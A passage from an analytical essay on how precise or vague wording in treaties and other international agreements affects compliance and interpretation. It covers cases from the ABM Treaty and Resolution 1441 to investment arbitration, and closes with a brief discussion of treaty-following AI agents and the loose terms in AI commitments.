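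Environmental law seems to be an exception. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2016) reports that about half of all agreements have provisions for resolving disputes. Less than a third of environmental agreements do, and the share is about twice as high for human rights agreements. Environmental agreements are therefore often vague without any procedure to make up for it. In the other fields, comparing vague with precise agreements partly means comparing agreements that have a tribunal with agreements that do not.

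### Clear violations and the conduct of war

The laws of war are a harder test because states have strong reasons to break them. *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009) covers wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Morrow and Hyeran Jo rated how each warring party treated each of its enemies on nine subjects, such as prisoners, poison gas and bombing from the air. Of the 947 cases for which they had evidence, the party complied fully in 41 per cent, mostly complied in 32 per cent, committed frequent or serious violations in 21 per cent, and more or less ignored the standard in 6 per cent.

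They also rated how clearly each party's acts violated the treaty, on a four-point scale. The clarity of a violation is related to the treaty's precision but distinct from it. Shooting prisoners in a camp clearly violates even a loosely worded treaty, while a detailed treaty can leave doubt about whether a captain under fire had to stop for survivors.

Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, looked at how closely one side's conduct followed the other's, because armies enforce the laws of war mainly through retaliation. This response was 28 to 162 per cent stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty than in other cases. Koremenos and Hong quote Morrow's figures on the clarity of the violation, which had a significant effect when at least one side had not ratified (p < 0.001) but not when both had.

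Clear wording may substitute for a shared legal duty, but the evidence that it adds little to one is thin. Only ten cases involved violations of disputed legality between two sides that had both ratified, and in all ten both sides had behaved well, so there was hardly anything to retaliate against. The treaties both sides ratified may also have been clear enough to leave few violations in doubt. Morrow first finds that clarity has little real effect on retaliation but later concludes that armies respond more strongly to clear violations.

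The ranking of subjects by compliance is a reason not to credit precision too quickly. Compliance was best on chemical and biological weapons and worst on the treatment of civilians. Prisoners of war ranked seventh out of eight, although the Geneva rules on prisoners are among the most precise in the laws of war. Aerial bombing ranked higher, at fourth, even though no treaty on it was ever in force. Morrow explains the order by how easily individual soldiers can commit a violation. A soldier cannot use gas unless a commander issues it, but anyone with a rifle can shoot a man trying to surrender. The subject affected compliance more than almost anything else in the study, by roughly one step on the four-step scale.

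Morrow deals with part of the selection problem by judging every army against the most recent treaty, whether or not its government had ratified it. He also accounts statistically for how each side's conduct influences the other's, but not for why negotiators wrote some of the treaties more precisely than others.

*Scraps of Paper?* (Fortna 2003) found that stronger ceasefire agreements went with a longer peace, even after controlling for conditions such as how decisive the victory was. The controls were meant to address the selection problem, which is that strong ceasefires may last because the two sides had already had enough of fighting. Fortna used hazard analysis, which estimates the risk that a war will resume at a given moment if it has not resumed already.

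However, Fortna counted specific terms as only one element of a "stronger" ceasefire, along with others such as demilitarized zones, peacekeepers and commissions to handle disputes. The result is therefore good evidence that the content of a ceasefire matters but weaker evidence that its precision does. Researchers can also control only for what they can measure, and nobody has a reliable measure of how much two governments privately want peace.

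### A text that four people drafted in three days

Linos and Pegram got around the selection problem by studying an agreement whose drafters had little chance to choose their wording strategically. In October 1991 about fifty people from 35 countries met in Paris to discuss national human rights institutions, which are public bodies that investigate complaints and advise governments on rights. Few of them represented governments, and few expected the meeting to produce a text. Four participants, from Australia, France, Mexico and the Philippines, drafted one behind the scenes. The meeting adopted it on the third day without debate, and in 1993 the UN General Assembly endorsed it unchanged as the Paris Principles.

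The Principles are non-binding. They firmly recommend some safeguards, such as a basis in law and a power to investigate. They recommend others flexibly, in optional, qualified or vague terms, such as a power to compel testimony. The drafters left out some useful safeguards, partly because they knew little about the ombudsmen of Spain and Latin America. Linos and Pegram recorded which of 22 safeguards each of 107 countries had adopted. They classified eight as firmly recommended, nine as flexibly recommended and five as not mentioned.

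Their argument assumes that the firm safeguards were not easier to adopt in the first place, so they checked this. Institutions that already existed in 1991 had 63 per cent of the firm safeguards and 64 per cent of the flexible ones. The two kinds of safeguard had caused about equal controversy at the meeting, and experts later rated them equally difficult to put into practice. The experts did consider the firm safeguards somewhat more important, but allowing for this hardly changed the result.

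Among institutions set up after the meeting, a safeguard that the Principles firmly recommended had a 74 per cent chance of being included, compared with 55 per cent for one they did not mention. Flexible wording had no detectable effect. The difference between firm recommendation and no mention was larger in authoritarian states (81 per cent against 42) than in democracies (73 per cent against 60).

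Linos and Pegram also compared institutions founded before and after the meeting. The table shows the estimated chance that an institution had each safeguard.

| Founding state | Firm, before | Firm, after | Flexible, before | Flexible, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All states | 65% | 78% | 65% | 58% |
| Democracies | 65% | 76% | 65% | 64% |
| Authoritarian states | 65% | 81% | 64% | 44% |

On average, an authoritarian state's institution would have gone from about 5.2 to 6.5 of the eight firm safeguards and from about 5.8 to 4.0 of the nine flexible ones. Its total would have fallen slightly, from 11.0 to 10.4. So the Principles may have changed which safeguards these governments adopted without increasing the number. A democracy's institution would have gained nearly one safeguard overall.

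Linos and Pegram suggest that a government that wants credit for meeting an international standard, but fears a strong watchdog, will focus on the parts that critics can easily check. This fits their case studies, in which campaigners used the firm wording to press politicians for safeguards, while politicians used the flexible wording to leave out safeguards that were common in their region.

The before-and-after comparison is the weaker part of the study, as Linos and Pegram acknowledge, because it compares different countries and includes only thirty authoritarian ones. The finding that flexible wording did no good is better supported than the finding that it did harm. The study also measures what governments wrote into law, which may not match how their institutions behave.

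Linos and Pegram's study also measures more than precision. They counted wording as "firm" only if it was precise, unconditional and not optional, and they sorted the safeguards mainly by whether the text used "shall" or "may". In the Paris climate agreement, the change from "shall" to "should" weakened a clause without making it any vaguer. The best causal evidence on wording therefore cannot separate the effect of precision from that of obligation.

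### How a qualified duty loses its force

Legal disputes help explain why flexible wording might have so little effect. Under the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, each party shall, "as far as possible and as appropriate", introduce procedures that require environmental impact assessments for its own projects. Costa Rica built a road along its border with Nicaragua without an assessment, and Nicaragua argued that this broke the provision. The International Court of Justice held in 2015 that the provision did not create a duty to carry out an assessment. The court gave no explanation, but Grandits considers the qualifying words a possible reason.

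Governments can read such a clause in the same way. An American advocate of joining the convention argued that it would not force the United States to do anything in any plausible scenario. Grandits considers this a misreading, because the qualifiers let a state choose measures according to its means but still require it to act. But the misreading is convenient, and a government that adopts it has no reason to change its conduct.

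Grandits also gives an example of loose wording that worked. The World Heritage Convention calls for states to protect their sites with "effective and active measures" that are appropriate for each country. During the conflict in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, park rangers were caught in the war zone. The convention's committee urged the government to use its army to protect the parks, and soldiers patrolled with the rangers. Drafters writing a detailed rule in 1972 would probably not have anticipated this. We can't tell from these examples how often flexible wording succeeds or fails, but having a committee that could say what was appropriate may have mattered.

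### Weapons in the Good Friday Agreement

The Good Friday Agreement of 10 April 1998 created a power-sharing government for Northern Ireland after three decades of violence. One of the hardest questions was when the Irish Republican Army (IRA) would give up its weapons. Britain had already tried a clear condition in March 1995, when it demanded that the IRA hand over some arms before its political ally, Sinn Féin, joined full talks. The IRA refused, and in February 1996 it ended its ceasefire with a bomb in London's Docklands.

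The 1998 text set May 2000 as the date for disarmament, two years after the referendums that approved the agreement. But the parties promised only to "use any influence they may have" to bring it about, in the context of the overall settlement. Sinn Féin maintained that it did not control the IRA, and linked disarmament to police reform and the withdrawal of British troops. David Trimble, who led the Ulster Unionist Party, wanted the IRA to start before Sinn Féin's politicians became ministers. On the day of the agreement, the British prime minister, Tony Blair, gave Trimble a letter stating the British view that disarmament should begin straight away, but the letter did not bind Sinn Féin.

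The two readings led to a dispute within months, because the parties had to form a government. Trimble refused to sit in government with Sinn Féin until December 1999, when he agreed in the expectation that disarmament would follow. The British government suspended the new institutions four times.

| Suspension | Immediate cause | What the IRA did next |
|---|---|---|
| February to May 2000 | No start on disarmament | Promised in May to put its arms "beyond use" and let outsiders inspect some of its stores |
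| One day each in August and September 2001 | Trimble's resignation over the weapons | Put a first batch of arms beyond use in October 2001 |
| October 2002 to May 2007 | Allegations of IRA spying inside the government | Disposed of more arms in 2003, and ended its campaign and disarmed in 2005 |

In September 2005, more than seven years after the referendums, an independent commission led by a Canadian general, John de Chastelain, reported that the IRA had disposed of all its arms. A Catholic priest and a Methodist minister had witnessed the disposal.

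The vague clause brought both parties into the agreement. A clear one would probably have kept one of them out, and the failure of the 1995 condition supports this. But the vague clause also harmed the people who had relied on it. Trimble had told unionists that the IRA would disarm, and each delay made that assurance harder to defend. His party lost its lead to the Democratic Unionist Party, which had opposed the agreement, and he lost his seat in Parliament in 2005. There is also little reason to credit the wording for the final disarmament. American opinion had hardened against armed groups after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and by early 2005 a bank robbery and a murder linked to IRA members had put Sinn Féin under heavy pressure.

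### Drought and the Israel–Jordan water agreement

Fischhendler, Wolf and Eckstein observe in *The Role of Creative Language in Addressing Political Asymmetries* that states sharing a river often use other arrangements instead of the standard principles of water law. The 1994 peace treaty between Israel and Jordan used the ambiguous phrase "rightful allocations", but its water annex also set exact quantities. Israel could take 12 million cubic metres from the Yarmouk river in summer and 13 million in winter, and Jordan would get the rest. Israel could take another 20 million from the Yarmouk in winter in return for delivering the same amount to Jordan from the Jordan River in summer.

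The annex did not specify what would happen to these quantities in a drought. The treaty had also left open the source of Jordan's extra 50 million cubic metres, and a joint committee had a year to plan how to find the water. The committee had three members from each country and nobody to break a tie, and the question soon went back to the political leaders. In May 1997 they agreed that Israel would supply about half the amount until the two countries found a permanent source.

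In the winter of 1998–99, rainfall in the Jordan Valley fell by about 60 per cent and the Yarmouk dropped to its lowest level in ninety years. In March 1999 Israel proposed to cut its water deliveries to Jordan by more than half. Israeli officials thought both countries should share the shortage. Jordan replied that the treaty set fixed amounts and made no exception for drought.

Jordan had the better argument on the text. A party that must supply a fixed quantity bears the risk of a shortage, and Jordan already bore that risk on the Yarmouk, where Israel took a fixed amount and Jordan took what was left. But the negotiators had never discussed this consequence openly enough for the Israeli public to accept it in a dry year. The governments settled the dispute between themselves within months, and Israel largely kept up its deliveries.

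*When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive* (Fischhendler 2008) uses the agreement to study when helpful ambiguity turns harmful. When both politics and the water supply are unstable, the parties treat an unclear clause as part of a wider quarrel rather than as a technical question about sharing water, and the clause becomes much harder to clarify. Fischhendler finds that this difficulty rises unevenly. There are early signs of trouble, but a disagreement that passes a certain threshold can become a conflict very quickly.

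The timing in 1999 fits this account. King Hussein of Jordan, who had made peace with Israel, had died in February, Israel was in an election campaign, and relations had not fully recovered from Israel's attempt to assassinate a Hamas leader in Amman in 1997. Water and politics have remained linked. Israel agreed in 2021 to sell Jordan additional water, and Ynet reports that Israel has since tied renewal of the deal partly to the Jordanian foreign minister's criticism of Israel.

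### Why the two disputes went differently

In both cases, events soon forced the parties to compare how they read the agreement, and neither agreement collapsed. The cases differed partly in what the parties could do at that point. Britain could suspend the Northern Irish institutions while most of the ceasefire, the prisoner releases and the police reform continued, which gave the parties time. Israel and Jordan had no similar way to gain time in the summer of 1999.

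In Northern Ireland, trust grew first, though only slightly and unevenly. Two foreign statesmen, Martti Ahtisaari of Finland and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa, began inspecting IRA arms stores in June 2000, more than a year before the IRA gave up any weapons. Trust between Israel and Jordan was declining when the drought came.

Neither agreement had a body that could decide what the disputed words meant. De Chastelain's commission had no power to rule on whether Sinn Féin had used its influence, but it could establish whether the weapons were gone. Its credibility did not depend on either side, though some unionists still complained that it published no photographs or inventory. The water committee consisted only of the two parties, so any disagreement between the governments also divided the committee.

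Two cases that differ in so many ways cannot show which of these factors mattered most. Israel and Jordan resolved their dispute faster, in months rather than the years the Northern Irish parties took. But the IRA had to disarm only once, and after 2005 nobody needed to know exactly what "use any influence" had required of Sinn Féin. Droughts recur, and a settlement between two governments in one dry year does not determine how their successors should share the next shortage. This fits Kaplow's argument that a rule is most worth drafting when the same situation will arise often.

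## Who decides later what a vague term means?

When drafters leave a question open, as Israel and Jordan did about drought, they pass the decision to whoever applies the text later. If two states promise "reasonable measures" to protect their cod, the size of their catch may depend on whether a fisheries minister, a joint committee or a foreign tribunal applies the phrase.

A bad interpretation is harder to correct in international law than in domestic law. A parliament that dislikes how judges have interpreted a statute can amend the statute. Abbott and colleagues point out that international law has no central legislature to overturn a self-serving interpretation. Amending a treaty normally requires the consent of the other parties, including any that benefit from the interpretation.

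### A laser in orbit and the 1972 missile treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972 to limit defences against each other's long-range missiles. De Tar (1988), in *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement*, explains that each country was deterred from striking first because it could not escape retaliation, and that a working shield would have removed that deterrent. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a research programme for such a shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), whose plans included weapons in space.

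Under Article V of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), neither side may "develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Article II defines an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. In Agreed Statement D, reprinted in the Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts* (1985), the two governments agreed that if systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers, were created in the future, specific limits on them "would be subject to discussion".

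For thirteen years, American governments told Congress that the ban in Article V of the ABM Treaty covered every technology. On 6 October 1985, Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty "approved and authorized" the testing and development of systems using new physical concepts. The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, had supplied the argument by reading the list of components in Article II as a definition. Under this reading, Article V banned only mobile versions of the 1972 components, and Agreed Statement D governed everything invented since. Defenders of the traditional reading replied that the word "currently" in Article II made the list illustrative, and that Agreed Statement D dealt with new kinds of fixed, land-based system, which Article V did not cover.

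| System | Traditional reading | 1985 reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor missile on a truck | No development, testing or deployment | The same |
| Laser at a fixed site on land | Development and testing allowed, deployment only by agreement | The same |
| Laser in orbit | No development, testing or deployment | Development and testing allowed, deployment only by agreement |

The traditional reading makes more sense of the treaty as a whole. Under Sofaer's 1985 reading, the two countries had banned tests of an orbiting radar but allowed tests of an orbiting laser that might upset the balance far more. But his reading had some basis. Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty, called the legal issue "ambiguous" in *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, a memo he wrote to McFarlane the day after the broadcast. Nitze recalled that the Soviet side had resisted strict controls on futuristic systems.

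Nitze also saw that the new reading would make it harder for Washington to argue that a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia broke the treaty. Moscow defended the radar by citing a single sentence that permitted large radars for tracking objects in space, while the American case relied on the purpose of the treaty as a whole. The new reading would undercut that case because it, too, took one sentence in isolation, in order to permit American lasers.

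Reagan settled the matter within the week, after a fashion. In a secret directive of 11 October, the White House's *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (1985), he called the broader reading of American rights "fully justified" but kept the programme within the restrictive one. He could afford to, because the planned research fitted the old reading anyway. (In this dispute "broad" usually means more permissive, though Nitze's memo uses it the other way round.)

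The announcement still did damage. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact*, the Soviet government said that such a programme would violate the treaty, many European allies objected, and Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator in 1972, complained that the new reading would gut it. The treaty had created a joint commission to "consider questions concerning compliance", but it could not rule on anything unless both governments agreed.

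The most effective resistance came from the United States Senate, which had approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2. *The Treaty Power* gives the fullest account, but it is partisan. Joseph Biden was a senator who led the opposition, and Ritch was a senior member of the Foreign Relations Committee's staff. They describe how Sofaer first claimed that officials' testimony to the Senate in 1972 supported the new reading. When senators checked the testimony and found that it didn't, he blamed "young lawyers" on his staff. He then argued that a president could disregard much of what the executive had told the Senate to win its consent.

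In the spring of 1987 Senator Sam Nunn published a detailed study that rejected Sofaer's account of both the negotiations and the Senate hearings. Sofaer reconsidered but kept his position. His 300-page reply concluded that the treaty was ambiguous and that officials had misled the Senate about its meaning, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*. Nunn and Senator Carl Levin attached an amendment to that year's defence bill that blocked any test allowed only under the broad reading, so Congress did not have to settle who was right.

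The Senate then tried to prevent a repetition. In May 1988 it approved a different treaty, on intermediate-range missiles, by 93 votes to 5 (Voteview, *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 586*). It attached a condition, drafted by Biden, that the United States must interpret the treaty according to the "common understanding" that the president and the Senate shared when the Senate consented. That understanding was based on the text and on what officials had told the Senate about it, and a president could adopt a different one only with the Senate's consent or a new statute. Reagan replied that such a condition could not change his constitutional powers (Reagan Library, 1988).

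According to the Aerospace Corporation (2021), the Clinton administration formally returned to the traditional reading in July 1993. When George W. Bush's administration wanted to go beyond what that reading allowed, it gave six months' notice under the treaty's withdrawal clause instead of reviving Sofaer's argument, and left in June 2002.

The episode shows that auto-interpretation has limits even where no court can act. Here the limits came mostly from within the United States: the Soviet Union could protest, but the Senate could withhold money. A government with a weaker legislature, or with a treaty that its legislators had never examined, would have been freer to adopt its own interpretation.

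### "Serious consequences" for Iraq

In November 2002 the Security Council voted unanimously for Resolution 1441, which found Iraq in "material breach" of its duty to disarm and gave it "a final opportunity to comply". Any new failure would be a further breach, and the Council would meet at once "to consider" it. The resolution also recalled that the Council had repeatedly warned Iraq of "serious consequences". Four months later the United States and Britain invaded, and governments disagreed about whether the Council had authorized the invasion.

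The phrase "serious consequences" could not carry an authorization by itself. When the Council approved the war to free Kuwait in 1990, it had used the words "all necessary means", and governments had come to treat that formula as the signal that force was allowed. The British government therefore built its case in several steps:

- Resolution 678 authorized force in 1990 to free Kuwait and restore peace in the region.
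- Resolution 687 suspended that authority in 1991, on condition that Iraq disarm, but did not end it.
- A material breach of the condition revived the authority.
- Resolution 1441 found such a breach, offered a last chance, and required the Council only to "consider" a further failure, not to decide what to do about it.

Opponents disputed nearly every step. They argued that Resolution 687 had ended the authority to use force, and that the ceasefire was a bargain between Iraq and the Council, so individual states could not declare it void. They also noted that Resolution 1441 did not state any consequence for a "material breach", and that the Council would hardly meet to consider a report if its members were already free to go to war.

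The United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002) summarizes the speeches after the vote, which seem at first to favour the opponents. The American ambassador, John Negroponte, said the resolution contained no "hidden triggers" and no "automaticity" on the use of force. Britain's ambassador also denied any "automaticity", and France, Russia, China and others welcomed this. Syria said it had voted in favour after assurances that nobody would use the resolution as a pretext for an attack.

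But "automaticity" was ambiguous too. Mexico took its absence to mean that force would need the Council's "prior, explicit authorization". Britain promised only that a new breach would return to the Council "for discussion". Negroponte added that if the Council failed to act, the resolution did not stop a state from defending itself or enforcing earlier resolutions. A government could therefore discuss a breach in the Council, fail to win support for force, invade anyway, and still claim that its use of force had not been automatic.

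Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, had to decide how to read Resolution 1441. On 7 March 2003 he advised the prime minister, Tony Blair, that its language "leaves the position unclear", as JURIST's *Iraq war legal advice [UK AG]* (2005) quotes him. He wrote that a reasonable case existed for going to war without another vote, but that a second resolution would be the safest course. Six days later, when a second resolution looked unlikely, he concluded that the "better view" was that Britain did not need one, according to *Advice on the legal basis for military action*, part of Britain's official Iraq Inquiry report.

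This view depended on strong evidence that Iraq had wasted its last chance. Goldsmith's office wrote to Blair's to confirm that Iraq had done so, and Blair's office replied that this was his unequivocal view. So Blair, who wanted to enforce the resolution, also decided that Iraq had broken it.

Goldsmith had also been unsure how a court would judge his argument. *Advice on the legal basis for military action* quotes him as saying that the Council's members had negotiated mostly in private, without agreed records, and that a court might refuse to consider what diplomats later claimed to have agreed. No court had jurisdiction, so nobody tested this. The Council could have interpreted its own resolution, but the United States and Britain could veto any finding against them, and France had threatened to veto a text that authorized war.

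Byers (2004), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, argues that the ambiguity was deliberate. The members had spent eight weeks on a five-page text and ruled out neither argument, so they almost certainly knew that both were available. In Britain, a plausible legal case mattered to a sceptical public. France and Russia gained time for inspections and may also have wanted to limit the damage to the law. If Washington had relied on a new right to strike first against distant threats, other states might have begun to do the same. A dispute over the wording of one resolution instead left the general rules on force unchanged. Byers calls this "legal damage control".

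There is strong evidence that the members saw the ambiguity, but weaker evidence for the damage-control motive. Byers cites newspaper reports that the French ambassador in Washington, Jean-David Levitte, urged American officials in February 2003 to drop the second resolution and rely on their own interpretation. These reports show what France preferred once war looked certain, but not what it intended in November, when Levitte told the Council that it would meet and "decide on a course of action".

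Byers also suggests that most governments sincerely believed their own reading, because they interpreted resolutions in different ways. Some looked for the Council's purpose and presumed that it wanted its demands enforced. Others required clear words before anyone could attack a sovereign state. Byers illustrates the first approach with the writings of Michael Wood, then the British Foreign Office's chief lawyer. Yet Wood told the Iraq Inquiry in 2010 that he had considered the invasion contrary to international law, so a lawyer could evidently interpret resolutions by their purpose and still conclude that the Council had not authorized the war.

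The ambiguity did allow four months of inspections and spared the Council an open defeat in November. It also made later negotiators warier. Byers notes that the Council worded its next main resolution on Iraq, in May 2003, so tightly that it left little room to claim the Council had approved the war after the fact.

### Tourists on the San Juan River

When states have accepted a court, its judges decide what a term means, and they may give it a meaning its drafters never considered. The San Juan River runs along part of the border between Nicaragua and Costa Rica. An 1858 treaty gave Nicaragua the whole river but gave Costa Rica a perpetual right of free navigation "con objetos de comercio". By the 1990s Costa Rican boats were carrying tourists, and Nicaragua began to charge and restrict them. Costa Rica sued in 2005.

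In *Dispute Regarding Navigational and Related Rights* (2009), the International Court of Justice interpreted the phrase in two parts. The first, *objetos*, was an ordinary ambiguity that the Court resolved with the usual tools of interpretation. The word can mean either "articles" or "purposes" in Spanish, and Nicaragua argued that Costa Rica could navigate only with articles of commerce, meaning cargo. The Court preferred "for the purposes of commerce" because the rest of the sentence refers to commerce with Nicaragua or with the interior of Costa Rica, and makes little sense if the phrase means goods. Nicaragua had also used "purposes" in an English translation it gave to an American arbitrator in the 1880s.

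The word *comercio* was harder to interpret. Nicaragua argued that in 1858 it covered trade in goods but not services such as carrying passengers. The Court did not decide whether this was right, because it held that the word's present meaning applied. It reasoned that states using a generic term in a treaty of unlimited duration must know that its meaning is "likely to evolve over time", and that judges should generally presume that the states intended it to evolve. Lawyers call this evolutionary interpretation. Commerce now includes paid transport of passengers, so Costa Rican companies could carry tourists.

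The presumption is partly a fiction. The negotiators in 1858 probably did not think about the future meaning of *comercio*, and a Nicaraguan negotiator who had foreseen tour boats might have insisted on a narrower word. Two members of the Court, Leonid Skotnikov and Gilbert Guillaume, reached the same result on the more cautious ground that Nicaragua had let tourist boats pass for years. Their approach lets the meaning change only as far as both states' conduct has taken it, while the majority's lets it change without either state having done anything.

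However, the Court held that the right did not cover Costa Rican police vessels, because police work is not commerce in either the older or the current sense of the word. It also held that Nicaragua could still regulate traffic for safety and to protect the environment.

### What the Paris Agreement requires

The International Court of Justice used this power on a much larger scale in July 2025, in a unanimous advisory opinion on climate change that the UN General Assembly had requested at Vanuatu's urging. The Court drew demanding duties from a treaty whose negotiators had worked hard to avoid them.

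The 2015 Paris Agreement sets no emissions limit for any country. Each party must prepare "successive nationally determined contributions that it intends to achieve", which are plans it writes for itself. Each plan "will represent a progression" beyond the last and "reflect its highest possible ambition". The parties aim to hold global warming "well below 2°C" and are "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C. Several large emitters, including the United States and Saudi Arabia, argued before the Court that each state could therefore decide what its plan contained.

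The Court disagreed on three main points.

| Words of the agreement | What the Court took from them |
|---|---|
| "well below 2°C" and "pursuing efforts" towards 1.5°C | 1.5°C is the parties' "agreed primary temperature goal" |
| "nationally determined contributions" | States have limited discretion, and the plans, "when taken together", must be capable of achieving that goal |
| "shall pursue domestic mitigation measures" | States must use due diligence, by a "stringent" standard, to carry out their plans |

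For the temperature goal, the Court relied on decisions the parties adopted at later climate conferences, such as their 2021 resolution in Glasgow to pursue the lower figure of 1.5°C. The Vienna rules on treaty interpretation allow this, and such decisions are a more secure basis than a presumption about what the parties to an 1858 treaty intended. But conference decisions are themselves compromises, often worded so that they bind nobody, and governments may not have realized that judges would use them to make the treaty stricter.

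The Court also held that a state may breach international law by failing to take appropriate action, and it mentioned fossil fuel subsidies and new licences for fossil fuel exploration. The Paris Agreement does not mention fossil fuels. This part of the opinion also rests on broader duties, including a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, which binds even states that never joined the agreement or have left it, as the United States did in January 2026.

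Critics of the Court's reading can fairly say that "nationally determined" was needed to get everyone to sign, and that judges should not change what was agreed. But if governments could put anything in their plans, "highest possible ambition" would mean nothing, and lawyers normally avoid readings that leave a phrase without meaning. Other critics thought the opinion too timid. Judge Abdulqawi Yusuf objected that the Court had answered in general terms and not spelled out what the states responsible for the most serious harm owed to those that suffered it.

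The opinion makes the commitment stronger but not much more precise. Suppose three countries must together cut their emissions by 90 units to meet the goal, and each pledges 25. Their plans fall 15 units short "when taken together", but the Court's test alone does not determine which country should have promised more. Each can claim its 25 was its highest possible ambition. National courts may have to decide each country's share, and they are likely to do so differently.

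### Arbitrators and "fair and equitable treatment"

States that dislike how others have interpreted a vague clause can try to write a clearer one. Investment treaties are the best test of whether this works, because there are about three thousand of them and investors have brought more than a thousand claims under them.

Most older investment treaties promise foreign investors "fair and equitable treatment" in a sentence or two. An investor that thinks a government has broken the promise can usually bring a claim before three arbitrators appointed for that case. In 1996 a Spanish company, Tecmed, bought a waste dump in northern Mexico, and two years later the Mexican authorities refused to renew its permit after local protests. Tecmed brought a claim under the treaty between Spain and Mexico. In 2003 the arbitrators held that the treaty's vague phrase required Mexico to respect an investor's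 basic expectations and to act "free from ambiguity and totally transparently". Few governments meet that test, but later tribunals quoted the passage many times.

The United States, Canada and Mexico had already tried to regain control over the meaning of "fair and equitable treatment". In 2001 they used a power in the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) to issue a binding interpretation that limited it to the minimum that customary law guarantees to foreigners. The United States wrote this limit into its next treaties. An annex to its 2004 trade agreement with Central America defines custom as the result of a "general and consistent practice of States" that they follow from a sense of legal obligation. The drafters hoped that investors would have to prove such a practice, which is difficult.

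A case against Guatemala tested the new wording. In 2006 its government declared that a contract with an American railway company, the Railroad Development Corporation, harmed the interests of the state. The company brought a claim under the Central American agreement. Guatemala argued that the company had not proved any customary rule from state practice, and other parties to the treaty, including the United States, supported that approach. The tribunal instead adopted a formula from a 2004 NAFTA award, reasoning that earlier awards were an efficient way to show what custom was. It found against Guatemala in 2012.

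In *Investment Arbitration and State-Driven Reform: New Treaties, Old Outcomes* (2022), Wolfgang Alschner shows that investment treaties have become longer and more exact, but that tribunals have often read them like the old ones. Lawyers on both sides cite earlier awards, most of which concern older treaties. A tribunal can then treat a new clause as merely spelling out what the old one already meant. Some treaties also promise an investor treatment as good as anyone else's, and investors have used that promise to borrow vaguer and more generous clauses from other treaties.

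Exceptions have caused similar problems. Canada and Colombia agreed that nothing in the investment chapter of their 2008 trade agreement should prevent measures necessary to protect the environment. When Colombia restricted mining in a high-altitude wetland, a Canadian company, Eco Oro, claimed compensation. In 2021 the tribunal held that the exception let Colombia adopt the measure but did not excuse it from paying compensation. Canada had told the tribunal that this reading was wrong, even though a Canadian company stood to gain from it. In the end Eco Oro received no damages because it could not prove its loss.

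Precise drafting may still help states, despite these cases. In *Glamis Gold v. United States*, decided under NAFTA in 2009, the tribunal required the investor to prove the content of custom, and the investor lost. A clear clause may also discourage weak claims, an effect that does not appear in disputes that reach an award. But the results contradict the idea that states recover control simply by adding words to a treaty. The same kind of arbitrators still apply the new text, with the same past awards to draw on.

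Canada and the European Union went further in their 2016 trade agreement. They listed the kinds of conduct that breach the standard, such as denial of justice and "manifest arbitrariness", and replaced arbitrators chosen for each case with a standing tribunal and an appeal body. The two parties can also issue interpretations that bind the tribunal. This approach has a better chance of working because it changes who interprets the standard as well as its wording. However, several EU countries have yet to ratify the investment chapter, and nobody has brought a case under it.

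### AI agents that follow treaties

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes AI agents as a new kind of decider. States would build these agents, which carry out complex tasks on their own, to obey their users except where an instruction would breach a designated treaty. A state could then assure others that its agents would keep an agreement even if its officials were tempted not to. The article argues that this could reduce the need for intrusive inspections and make it harder for states or their agents to exploit loopholes.

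An AI agent that refuses to breach a treaty has to determine what the treaty requires, and the article considers two ways to handle unclear terms. The agents could apply the ordinary Vienna rules of interpretation, or states could write special rules into treaties designed for AI agents and set up arbitral or judicial bodies to go with them. The article leaves many of the technical and legal questions open.

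The Vienna rules would not be enough on their own. Sofaer and Nunn both claimed to apply accepted methods to the same treaty and negotiating records, but they reached opposite conclusions about a laser in orbit. If each state trains and instructs its own agents, an agent is likely to adopt its government's reading, which would still be auto-interpretation, but faster and on a larger scale. An American agent following official guidance might have refused on 5 October 1985 to plan an orbital laser test and agreed two days later, although the treaty had not changed.

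Agents could also help by making standards cheaper to apply. In the earlier invented example, a standard cost 10 units to draft and 10 to apply to each case, against 100 and 1 for a rule. If agents cut the cost of applying the standard to 1, it would be cheaper than the rule however many cases arose. But this saving depends on the two sides' agents agreeing. If they don't, the states will have more disputes, and sooner.

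The article describes the treaty text as a "stable" and "certified" reference for the agents. But a term's meaning can change while the text stays the same, as happened with *comercio*, so somebody would have to tell the agents when a court ruling or a later agreement had changed what a term required. A joint body with authority over both sides' agents could do this, and could test before deployment whether they answered hard cases the same way. States would have to give that body about as much power as they now give a court, and those that refuse to let courts rule on security matters may well refuse this too.

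## What do the terms in AI commitments leave undecided?

No joint body of that kind exists for the promises that governments and companies have made about AI. They have announced several since 2023, and most depend on a term that the text describes loosely or not at all. Some of these gaps do little harm because the promise requires little of anyone. In other cases, whether the promise commits anyone to anything depends on how the term is interpreted.

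### "Today's most advanced models"

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety in November 2023. The declaration identifies particular risks at the "frontier" of AI, by which it means "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The term also covers some narrower systems that could cause harm.

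This is a definition of a sort, since it gives a test for what belongs in the category. But the test compares models with one another, and the declaration doesn't specify how to measure capability or who should do the comparing. The word "today" is also ambiguous, because it can mean November 2023 or the day someone reads the text.

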